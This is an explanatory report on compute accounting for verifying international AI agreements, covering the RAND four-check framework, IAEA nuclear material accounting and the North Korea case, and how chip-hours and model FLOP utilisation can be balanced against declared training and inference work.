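# Compute accounting and workload reporting for AI data centres under international agreements

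## What compute accounting has to show

Compute accounting compares the computing that a group of AI chips did with the computing that their operator has declared and can substantiate. Researchers propose it as a way to check compliance with international agreements that would limit how companies and states build or run the most powerful AI systems. The prover is the party that must show it complied, which could be a data-centre operator, a company, or the state answering for them. The verifier is the party that checks the prover's claims, which could be another state, an international body or its inspectors.

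### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor built to do very many simple arithmetic operations at once. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example in the literature. A server holds several chips, a cluster consists of racks of servers joined by a fast network, and a data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters.

The chips do two main kinds of AI work, training and inference. In training, a program runs through a large body of data to produce a model, repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer users' questions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that most chips that run AI can also train it. An operator who claims to do only inference may therefore own the hardware that a forbidden training run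 would need, and an inspector cannot tell what the chips were used for by counting them.

Computing work can be measured in FLOP or in chip-hours. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and researchers usually give the size of a training run in FLOP. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Chip-hours are easier to count, but converting them into FLOP requires knowing how fast the chips ran. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed, or about 130 million chip-hours. At 17% of peak speed, the same number of chip-hours would yield half as many FLOP.

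### Why a treaty would count computing

Training a powerful model takes chips, data, algorithms, skilled people and electricity, and an agreement could in principle limit any of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, compares these inputs by their specialisation, meaning how far their use is confined to large-scale AI work, and by their physical footprint.

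| Resource | Specialised to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Chips are specialised enough that inspectors can leave unrelated businesses alone, and bulky enough to be hard to hide. Algorithms are also specialised, but anyone can copy them onto a disk and carry them out of the building.

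Electricity use is the closest alternative to compute as the quantity an agreement could limit. Large AI data centres often have their own substations or a power plant next door, so they stand out on a grid, though an operator could avoid this by spreading the chips over many sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. Power measurements are more useful for estimating how hard known AI chips are working than for setting an agreement's limits.

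The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two further reasons to focus verification on compute. Governments can withhold chips, but not a published algorithm. And a single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system needs the cooperation of relatively few firms.

Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and better measurement will not fix that. Engineers keep finding algorithms that need less compute, so a fixed limit permits more capable models every year. Baker and colleagues accept this and think it is probably unworkable to keep any fixed amount of compute out of reach indefinitely. In their view, verification serves to keep the newest capabilities under observation while others prepare defences.

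### Two declarations and four checks

The RAND scheme starts with self-reporting. Organisations would declare which large clusters they own and what they used them for. A declaration of use would include the model's weights, training code, training data and usage data, plus technical records such as intermediate results. These are a company's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues want the prover to submit them only through technology that hides them from the verifier. Declarations of ownership are less sensitive. They could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

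Suppose an operator declares a cluster of 20,000 chips and reports that it spent two months of the past quarter training one model and one month serving another to customers. The operator could be breaking the agreement in four ways, and the framework has a check for each.

- Accuracy check (1A): did the declared use happen as reported? The operator may have trained a dangerous model in those two months and filed the records of a harmless one.
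- Compliance check (1B): does the declared use, taken as true, obey the rules? The operator may have honestly reported a model that lacked a required approval, hoping that nobody would notice.
- Completeness check (2A): did the declared cluster also do large work that the operator did not report? The training may have taken five weeks instead of two months, with a secret job filling the rest.
- Hidden-cluster check (2B): does the operator have another large cluster that it never declared? It might stand alone or occupy a corner of a data centre that inspectors already visit.

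Baker and colleagues adapted this structure from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states' declarations about nuclear material are both correct and complete.

The four checks together imply compliance by elimination. Any large use of AI chips is either declared or undeclared. If it is declared, 1A establishes that it took place as the prover described, and 1B establishes that the described use is allowed. If it is undeclared, it ran either on a declared cluster, which 2A rules out, or on an undeclared one, which 2B rules out. The argument is deductive, but its premises come from measurement and inspection, which give probabilities. A verifier would have to decide how much confidence is enough; Baker and colleagues mention 90% as an example.

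### The weakest check, and violations in small pieces

A cheat needs only one way through. A prover who wants to avoid detection will therefore pick the check that is least likely to catch it, and the chance of detection for the whole regime falls to the chance at that check:

$$p_{\text{regime}} \approx \min(p_{1A},\, p_{1B},\, p_{2A},\, p_{2B})$$

If a regime would catch a violation 95% of the time at three of the checks but only 30% of the time at the hidden-cluster check, a calculating prover would hide a cluster and be caught 30% of the time. Raising the completeness check from 95% to 99% would cost money without making that prover more likely to be caught.

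Baker and colleagues qualify this rule in two ways. A secret data centre costs far more than a falsified log, so a prover might choose to falsify the log even at a higher risk of detection. The rule also assumes that the prover commits the whole violation in one place.

A prover could split forbidden work between declared and hidden clusters to avoid detection. Suppose an agreement forbids undeclared computing above some amount T, and both the completeness check and the hidden-cluster check reliably catch anything of size T. A prover that secretly runs 0.9T on its declared clusters and another 0.9T on hidden ones passes both checks, despite doing 1.8T of forbidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest adding a buffer by halving the detection threshold each time a verification goal is split in two. After two rounds of splitting, each of the four checks has a quarter of the original threshold.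 For a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the completeness check would have to detect 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This is difficult for methods that rely on sampling and estimation, because smaller violations are more likely to fall within the margin of error.

### How large is "large"

The same margin of error sets a minimum size for the clusters and uses an agreement can cover. Baker and colleagues call a cluster large if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end AI chips. The chips can be in many places, provided one entity controls them. A use is large if it takes as much computing as thousands of such chips can do over several months. These definitions are deliberately vague, since a somewhat smaller cluster can do the same job in somewhat more time and no particular number is a natural boundary. Baker and colleagues note that frontier development was approaching hundreds of thousands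 of chips in early 2025, so negotiators could choose a much higher threshold.

A much lower threshold would also have to cover consumer hardware. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about the computing power of 33 H100s, so a verifier who wanted to monitor groups of only tens of AI chips would have to make sure that nobody anywhere had secretly bought a hundred gaming cards.

The floor leaves two gaps. First, a small group of chips can run a powerful model once it has been trained, and even a deployment that small may be dangerous. Second, many sites can train one model together over long-distance connections. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a ban on large training runs would push violators towards this kind of distributed training, with perhaps 5,000 chips at each site, and that verifiers might have to monitor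 even fairly small data centres as a result. The RAND definition covers this case in principle, because it adds up scattered chips under common control, but someone still has to establish that the chips are under common control.

### What the accuracy and completeness checks leave open

The discussion below covers the accuracy check (1A) and the completeness check (2A). If both succeed, the verifier knows what the declared clusters did, within some margin. Check 1B addresses whether that work was permitted, and it depends on how well anyone can test an AI model for the properties the rules mention.

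The hidden-cluster check is a more serious dependency, because if it fails, a prover can keep honest records for every declared cluster and do the forbidden work somewhere else. Its failure also weakens the other two checks. The completeness check needs a true count of the chips in a facility, and a cluster concealed inside a known data centre makes that count too low. The accuracy check relies partly on forgery requiring a lot of computing. A prover with no spare computing will struggle to fabricate the records of a training run that never happened, but secret chips would provide it.

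Designers of particular systems tend to set the problem aside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses 1A and 2A but excludes 2B. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft posted on LessWrong, concedes that its proposed system fails if a government and its companies can build data centres unknown to the verifier. It calls this a very important problem and expects the solution to be more political than technical. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and the buildings may be hard to find.

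Compute accounting can reasonably cover declared clusters and leave the search for undeclared ones to other methods, as long as nobody treats a clean result on declared clusters as proof of compliance. Effective checks on those clusters remove the easiest way to cheat. A violator would then have to obtain thousands of unrecorded chips and house, power and staff them in secret.

### Rules that need fewer checks

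Not every agreement needs all four checks. A cap on how much computing power a country may own applies regardless of what the chips do, so it needs only declarations of ownership and the hidden-cluster check, without any compute accounting.

The accuracy check is enough for rules that require a party to do something. If a company has promised to give foreign users access to a particular model, the verifier has to confirm that this model, not a cheaper substitute, produced the answers. The verifier does not need to know what else the company's chips were doing.

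Rules that restrict training but leave deployment free fall in between. The verifier must first establish how much of the total compute goes to development. Cloud companies might classify the jobs on their machines, or engineers might lock some chips into small fixed groups that are impractical for training. The full set of checks then applies only to the development share.

A general prohibition is the hardest case for compute accounting, because showing compliance means accounting for everything that large clusters did and did not do. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains such a prohibition. Its article on chip use provides for continuous verification of total use at declared clusters and for rerunning declared work.

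### How the term changed its meaning

"Compute accounting" originally had a more modest meaning. Baker and colleagues trace the term to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage and colleagues, 2020) and to Heim and colleagues' work of 2024. Heim and colleagues, writing about domestic regulation of cloud companies, used it for techniques that estimate how much computing one customer used on a cluster, so that a regulator could see whether the customer might have crossed a reporting threshold. The estimate could come from billing records, which show how many chips the customer rented and for how long, or from measurements of the hardware. Either method gives an upper limit on the compute used for any one training run. A customer who used 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total cannot have trained a model with 10<sup>26</sup>, whatever the individual jobs were.

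Such a ceiling helps little when the customer is a large AI company whose legitimate use is far above the threshold every month. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart described a further step, in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier confirms the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. They called the last part non-trivial and pointed to forthcoming work by Baker and colleagues. The resulting RAND paper uses "compute accounting" in its newer sense, in which the verifier compares an estimate of all the computing done with the computing that verified declarations explain. The difference is unaccounted compute, and the aim is to make it too small for a large secret job.

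The older sense is still in use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes "compute usage accounting" as a total that a cloud provider calculates for each customer and reports twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for export controls. This total measures the computing consumed, but the method provides no second figure to compare it with.

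### Hash commitments and trusted clusters

Nearly every proposal uses two tools, because the prover will not reveal its secrets and the verifier will not rely on the prover's word. The simpler tool is the hash commitment. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file that matches the first one's string. The prover computes these strings while the work is going on and gives them to the verifier immediately, but keeps the files. Months later, the verifier picks some of the strings at random and the prover has to produce the matching files, which it cannot do if it has altered them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* relies on this kind of sampling to limit the work of checking. A commitment proves only that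 a record has not changed since the prover committed to it. A record forged before then will still match its hash, so the verifier also needs some way to test what is in the file.

The usual proposal is to run that test in a trusted cluster, a small computing facility secured by both sides, where secret data can enter and only agreed answers can leave. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies, guards and operates the machines, so it can rely on the results. The prover controls the room around them. It blocks or monitors every outgoing connection, perhaps with a metal enclosure against radio signals, and checks people for storage devices as they leave. The answer that leaves the cluster might be a single yes or no. A longer answer would help the verifier understand an odd result, but even a few kilobytes could reveal the outline of a secret algorithm.

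The idea has several names. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes neutral data centres that the parties build together, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, pairs a "mutually verified data center" with special monitoring hardware in the prover's own facilities. The Oxford report concludes that verifying AI work in data centres looks possible within a few years, given a serious effort. However, Scher and Thiergart say that computing infrastructure both sides trust would be difficult to achieve, and Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as an open engineering problem.

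## How nuclear inspectors account for declared material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps track of nuclear material, mainly uranium and plutonium, which can fuel a reactor or, in some forms, a bomb. It carried out its first field inspection in 1962. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, known as safeguards. The state is the prover and the IAEA is the verifier. The IAEA's model text for NPT safeguards agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities.

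### From declaration to balance

The state sends the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material and a description of each facility. The description covers the layout of the plant, the form and quantity of the material, and its route through the building (IAEA, 2022, *Safeguards Glossary*). For a new facility, the state must send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors then visit to confirm that the plant matches its description, and they may check again at any stage of the plant's life.

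The IAEA next divides the plant into material balance areas. It draws each boundary so that the operator can measure everything that crosses it and, when necessary, the stock inside. To protect commercially sensitive information about a process step, the state can ask for a special area around that step, so that the accounts depend on what enters and leaves it.

The operator keeps a ledger for each area, recording material batch by batch, with plutonium in grams. The state uses these ledgers to prepare inventory change reports, physical inventory listings and material balance reports, the three kinds of report named in *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use*, a model annex to the agreements.

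About once a year, the operator measures all the material in the area and compares the result with the ledger. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = (P_B + X - Y) - P_E$$

Here P<sub>B</sub> is the stock at the start of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, including measured waste, and P<sub>E</sub> is the stock the operator measures at the end. Suppose an area starts with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg. According to the ledger, 130 kg should remain. If the operator measures only 128 kg, MUF is 2 kg.

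Whether 2 kg is alarming depends on the facility. At a power station, the fuel stays in assemblies that inspectors can count, so MUF should be exactly zero and anything else needs an explanation. Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases almost never get zero, because every measurement has some error. MUF can even be negative, which means the plant appears to have gained material.

For these plants, the IAEA combines the errors of the individual measurements into a standard deviation for the whole balance, σ<sub>MUF</sub>. It typically treats MUF as significant if it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero. Raising this threshold means inspectors can miss larger losses, but lowering it means they investigate ordinary measurement error more often. The IAEA gives 1% as an example of an acceptable false-alarm rate.

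### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors try to detect the loss of a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive. This amount allows for losses in manufacturing, so it is not the same as a critical mass. The faster a state could turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, the sooner inspectors try to detect a loss. The detection times in the last column are goals from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, which permits longer times in states where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

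| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Separated uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Either of these in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

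The conversion times assume that the state has already built the necessary workshops and practised with dummy parts. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

### Why a large plant is harder to check

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. When such a plant closes its plutonium balance, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 1%. That is a respectable measurement for a chemical plant handling radioactive liquid, but the error in kilograms grows with the amount of plutonium, while a significant quantity is fixed at 8 kg.

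The table applies the same 1% to three hypothetical plants. Its last column gives the annual loss that a test of MUF would detect 90% of the time with a 1% false-alarm rate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that loss is about 3.6 standard deviations of MUF.

| Plutonium handled per year | One standard deviation | In significant quantities | Loss detected 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
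| 100 kg | 1 kg | 0.125 | 3.6 kg |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 1 | 29 kg |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 10 | 289 kg |

At the smallest plant, the balance would almost certainly reveal a loss of 8 kg. At the largest, removing 8 kg over the year would raise the chance of an alarm from 1% to about 1.3%, and the balance would reliably detect only a loss of about 36 significant quantities or more.

Taking more measurements reduces only random errors, which tend to cancel out. A scale that reads slightly low does so for every batch, so the error grows in proportion to the amount of material weighed. The 1% figure comes from operating experience in the 1970s, so a modern plant may do better. Halving it would still leave the largest plant with a standard deviation of five significant quantities.

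An operator can remove material and let the loss appear openly as material unaccounted for (MUF), hoping the IAEA will attribute it to measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. The accounts show the full loss, so the concealment depends entirely on the expected measurement error being large enough to explain it.

Closing the balance more often helps inspectors detect some thefts. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps detailed inventory data continuously available to the IAEA and estimates what is inside each piece of equipment. If the largest plant closed its balance monthly with the same 1% uncertainty, each balance would cover about 667 kg and have a standard deviation of 6.7 kg. Inspectors could then detect a sudden loss of 24 kg, compared with 289 kg before. But an operator who removed 8 kg in twelve equal monthly portions would take only 0.67 kg each time,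 a tenth of the standard deviation. Inspectors can add up successive balances to look for a trend, but the systematic errors also add up.

### What inspectors add to the balance

The test for material unaccounted for (MUF) uses the operator's own figures, so it cannot detect false figures that are consistent with each other. For example, an operator could empty some containers and keep recording them as full. To catch this, inspectors have to measure containers themselves and compare the results with the records.

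They choose the containers at random. The number they need is approximately

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right)$$

where N is the number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing the theft, and D is the number of containers from which the operator would have to take material to obtain one significant quantity. Take a store of 1,000 containers holding 2 kg of plutonium each. An operator who wanted 8 kg could empty four of them, and inspectors would need to check 438 containers for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four. If the operator instead took a tenth of the contents from 40 containers, a sample of 56 would be enough to include one, but the inspectors would need instruments that could reliably notice a 10% shortfall. In practice, the IAEA divides its sample between quick checks for empty containers and slower measurements for small losses.

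Seals and cameras reduce how often inspectors have to repeat this work. A simple seal closes a wire loop around a container, so nobody can open the container without breaking the seal. The seal also has unique markings, so inspectors can tell if someone has replaced it. Electronic seals monitor a loop of optical fibre and log each opening. Cameras record activity while the inspectors are away. If the seal is intact and the recording shows nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement. For example, they can leave a reactor core under seal between refuellings and check the fuel when the operator next opens the core.

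When a seal is broken, the IAEA measures the material again to determine whether anyone removed any, because somebody may have broken the seal by accident.

Other checks guard against specific ways of cheating. Two facilities could lend each other material so that inspectors count it twice, so the IAEA inspects both at about the same time. An operator could exaggerate the amount thrown away as waste, so inspectors also verify discards. At some research reactors, inspectors calculate the power output from the temperature and flow of the coolant, which can show whether the reactor has secretly produced material.

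Accounting for declared material takes more effort at plants that process it in loose form. The model agreement limits routine inspections to 50 person-days a year at a reactor or sealed store, but sets the limit at 450 person-days or more for other facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%.

If the IAEA still considers a state's information, including its explanations, inadequate after routine work, it can request a special inspection. The state and the agency must then consult at once. Routine inspectors may go only to measurement points and other locations agreed in advance, but a special inspection can extend to other places and records.

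### North Korea, 1992 and 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until 10 April 1992. According to the IAEA's 1993 briefing to the UN Security Council, the initial report North Korea submitted on 4 May 1992 listed a nearly completed reprocessing plant, the Radiochemical Laboratory, where North Korea said it had processed a small quantity of plutonium in 1990.

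North Korea told inspectors that it had run the plant only once, using fuel from its experimental power reactor. The inspectors sampled the plutonium and liquid waste that supposedly came from that run. The composition of plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so the inspectors could use the samples to check North Korea's account. By July 1992 the evidence had begun to contradict it. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains that the plutonium did not match the declared fuel history, and that the plutonium, the waste and the fuel history could not all belong to a single run.

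According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the mismatch suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium. The mismatch did not show how much, and in January 1993 IAEA officials told the North Koreans that the amount could be grams or kilograms, anything from a laboratory sample to possibly enough for a weapon.

Waste from earlier runs could have narrowed the range, and the IAEA had reason to believe that two sites near the plant held some. Officials had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and seen what appeared to be a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it also had an underground level. North Korea refused a further visit because the sites were military and because the IAEA had used information from a third party. The agency replied that a military site was not exempt if there was reason to think it relevant, and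 that its own samples had first raised the doubts.

The dispute then moved quickly:

- On 9 February 1993, the Director General requested access to both sites and to further records under the special-inspection article.
- On 25 February, the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, declared the access essential and urgent.
- On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. The IAEA answered that the safeguards agreement remained in force in the meantime.
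- On 1 April, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council and the General Assembly.

The IAEA's Board found that North Korea had broken its agreement, a conclusion the Director General had based on the denial of access. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that no diversion had taken place, but it did not find that North Korea had diverted plutonium to weapons. The agreement allowed the Board to report a case solely because the IAEA could not rule out diversion. This provision is useful for any inspection regime because a state could otherwise benefit from destroying or withholding evidence.

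The referral did not settle the original question. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE International, a campaign group. Letters circulated by the United Nations show that the two sides were still arguing in September about whether to discuss the inconsistencies. By 1994, North Korea claimed a "unique status" under the treaty. In a statement circulated by the United Nations (1994), it said it would accept inspections only to confirm that it had diverted nothing since February 1993. Those inspections would not cover the period in which the undeclared plutonium would have been produced.

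The samples revealed the first inconsistencies about nine months before the referral. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state needs one to three weeks to turn a pure plutonium compound into weapon parts.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA had always been entitled to apply safeguards to all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, but it had concentrated on material at declared facilities. After the discovery of undeclared activities in several states, it began a reform programme in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. Part of the programme needed new legal powers, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States adopt this protocol alongside their main safeguards agreement.

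A state with a protocol has to report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and some material previously outside routine accounting. Inspectors gain what the protocol calls complementary access to more locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They may take environmental samples, for instance by wiping a surface with a clean cloth. Laboratories can analyse single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across to work out what kind of nuclear material someone handled there. The state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

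The IAEA is not allowed to check the extra declarations mechanically or systematically, and it needs separate approval from its Board to take samples over a wide area.

With a protocol in force, the IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. To do so, it must find no sign of diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, or undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the state. A clean material balance does not satisfy the second or third condition, which correspond closely to the completeness and hidden-cluster checks in the RAND framework.

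According to figures from the early 2020s on Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, the IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion for 72 countries and was still evaluating 60 others. For 45 more without a protocol, it could vouch only for declared material.

The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT have a much weaker arrangement. They offer selected facilities for inspection and can withdraw material from safeguards, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports. An AI agreement that copied this arrangement would exempt much of the computing it was meant to control, because the United States and China are among the five.

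### What carries over to computing

Chips resemble fuel assemblies in that inspectors can count, tag and seal each one, and a missing one should require an explanation. The computing they do is more like the material in a reprocessing plant, because the verifier has to estimate a large flow and look for a small loss. Checking chip-hours against declared work will therefore have the same problem with scale. If the error stays at a fixed percentage, an operator could hide ten times as much work in a cluster of 100,000 chips as in one of 10,000.

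The significant quantity is harder to apply to compute. The value for plutonium stayed at 8 kg between the 2001 and 2022 editions of the glossary because it depends on the physics of a bomb. As algorithms improve, negotiators would have to keep revising the amount of compute that inspectors must be able to detect.

A larger difference is that nuclear material lasts. Plutonium that was in a store in January is still there in December unless someone moved it, and inspectors can weigh it again. Its composition also preserves some of its history, so samples taken in 1992 could contradict an account of what happened in 1990. Chip-hours leave no stock for inspectors to measure at the end of a reporting period. A secret training run produces a model, but the operator can copy it elsewhere and delete the original, leaving no trace on the chips.

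If a camera fails or a seal breaks at a plutonium store, inspectors can make up for the missing record by measuring the contents again. Inspectors at a data centre would need another record made while the chips were running, because there would be nothing left to measure afterwards.

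## Balancing chip-hours against declared work

Electricity meters and other sensors can record a cluster's activity. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to use these records to find unaccounted compute, the counterpart of material unaccounted for (MUF) in nuclear accounting. Method A compares the chip-hours used with the chip-hours the declared work should have taken. Method B estimates the number of arithmetic operations from power use and compares it with the number declared. Method C checks whether the physical activity recorded in each chip-hour resembles that of a declared job.

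All three need declarations that have already passed the accuracy check, because a prover that gets credit for work it never did can use that credit to hide other work.

### Counting the hours

Counting chip-hours is the easiest part, and Baker and colleagues expect it to need no significant research. They suggest putting an electricity meter on the unit that distributes power to each server, sealed in packaging that shows tampering and monitored by cameras. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. Many physical quantities vary with chip-hours, so other sensors might also work. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and they could compare the total metered electricity with the heat the building gives off.

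An operator who knew when the next reading was due could slow the chips down for it, so the meter must take readings at random times or so often that slowing down for each one is impractical. The operator also worries that a meter could contain spying equipment. Baker and colleagues borrow from IAEA practice to address this. Inspectors would read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner could examine a random sample of the devices.

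A declared cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, has 72 million chip-hours available over 30 days. Suppose the meters show that the chips were active for 66.7 million of these and idle for the rest, because of repairs, restarts and gaps between jobs. The balance then starts from 66.7 million. If a prover could make working chips look idle, it could use the other 5.3 million chip-hours to perform about 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 40% of peak speed.

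### Why hours do not give operations

No meter outside a chip directly measures its rate of computation. Baker and colleagues say that utilisation, the share of peak speed a chip achieves, ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the kind of work, the hardware and the programming. The 66.7 million active hours could therefore represent 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 1% utilisation or ninety times as much at 90%.

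Much of the variation comes from chips waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that scattering a job at random across a cluster of 512 chips can make it two to three times slower, because the network becomes congested. Inference varies even within a single answer. Scher and Thiergart explain that a language model uses the arithmetic units heavily while reading a prompt, but depends more on memory speed while writing the reply.

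Engineers use two measures of utilisation. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations the model needs, and it is the standard measure for training:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOP per token}}{\text{peak FLOP per second}}$$

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives the training cost of one token as approximately

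$$\text{FLOP per token} \approx 6P + 12\,L\,d\,s$$

where P is the number of weights in the model, L the number of layers, d their width and s the length of the text sequence. The 6 comes from two operations per weight when the model processes the token, and about four more when the program works out how to adjust the weights. Ignoring the final term, a model with 500 billion weights trained on 27 trillion tokens needs about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

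Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts every operation the chip performs, including repeated ones. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. If a program repeats the whole forward pass, it does about eight operations per weight instead of six, so HFU is a third higher than MFU. Scher and Thiergart describe an operator who declares a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The undeclared 0.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could come from legitimate recalculation or from a secret job.

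They add that HFU is easier to measure from outside than MFU, because calculating MFU requires knowing how many tokens the chips processed. Counters inside the chip make HFU even easier to measure. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) estimates utilisation on Nvidia chips by multiplying the share of time the matrix units are busy by the ratio of the chip's clock speed to its maximum. In controlled tests with known matrix multiplications, the corrected estimate was within two percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time. However, these counters are on the prover's own chips, and Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier who trusted the counters would not need external sensors.

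### Method A: assuming the work ran efficiently

Method A converts the declared operations into the time they should have taken:

$$\text{chip-hours accounted for} = \frac{\text{declared model FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per hour} \times \text{assumed MFU}}$$

The verifier sets both numbers in the denominator, the peak speed and the MFU, high because underestimating them would overstate the time the prover's work needed. It may not want to rely on the manufacturer's figure for peak speed, since a chip company could collude with a prover from the same country. It could compare the chips with known ones, or take a few apart and scan them. The MFU is much harder to establish than the peak speed.

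Suppose the prover in the example honestly declares 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training and 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of inference, and that it achieved 40% MFU in training and 30% in inference. A chip at peak speed does 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in an hour, so the training took 55.6 million chip-hours and the inference 11.1 million. Together they account for all 66.7 million active chip-hours.

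The verifier does not know these percentages, so it uses 50% for training, which it considers the best achievable, and 30% for inference. At 50%, the training should have taken only 44.4 million chip-hours. That leaves 11.1 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for a secret run of 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 40% MFU.

A verifier could avoid this false alarm by accepting 40% instead. But a prover who secretly reaches 50% would then finish the declared training in 44.4 million chip-hours and get credit for 55.6 million. It could use the 11.1 million hours it saved for a secret run of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the accounts would still balance.

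| Real training MFU | MFU the verifier assumes | What the cluster did | Unexplained chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | Declared work only | 0 |
| 40% | 50% | Declared work only | 11.1 million |
| 50% | 40% | Declared work and a secret run | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | Declared work and a secret run | 11.1 million |

A verifier who assumes 50% cannot tell a slow honest prover from a fast dishonest one using the balance alone, because both produce the same result.

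The amount a dishonest prover can hide in this way is

$$F_{\text{hidden}} = D\left(\frac{m}{a} - 1\right)$$

where D is the declared training in FLOP, m the real MFU and a the MFU the verifier assumes. The hidden amount grows in proportion to the declared work. If an agreement set a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the completeness check had to catch a quarter of that, neither secret run in the example would be large enough to matter after one month. Over three months, the same ten-point error would hide 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. To keep the hidden amount below a quarter of the limit, a verifier would have to assume at least 45.3% when the truth was 50%. With a million chips, it would have to assume at least 49.5%.

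Inference also adds uncertainty, even though it makes up only 13% of the declared operations here. If the verifier accepted an inference MFU of 15% from a prover who really achieved 30%, it would credit the prover with another 11.1 million hours. Low utilisation can be legitimate, because a company may accept it to give users faster answers.

Data from Nvidia suggest that honest provers often fall well short of 50% MFU. Pedersen and colleagues examined 608 training jobs that an internal research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. The average MFU was 25%. The 49 jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35%, while the nine largest, on 5,888 chips each, averaged 13.6%. A separate review of several large internal clusters found an average of about 20%, although the company considers 35–50% healthy. If a verifier assumed 50% for a cluster that averaged 25%, the declared work would explain only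 half of the active hours.

Companies presumably tune their largest training runs more carefully than research jobs like these. Baker and colleagues say an MFU of around 50% is already common in training, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming for more than 40%. But a declared cluster also runs experiments and failed attempts, and the balance has to include the chip-hours they use.

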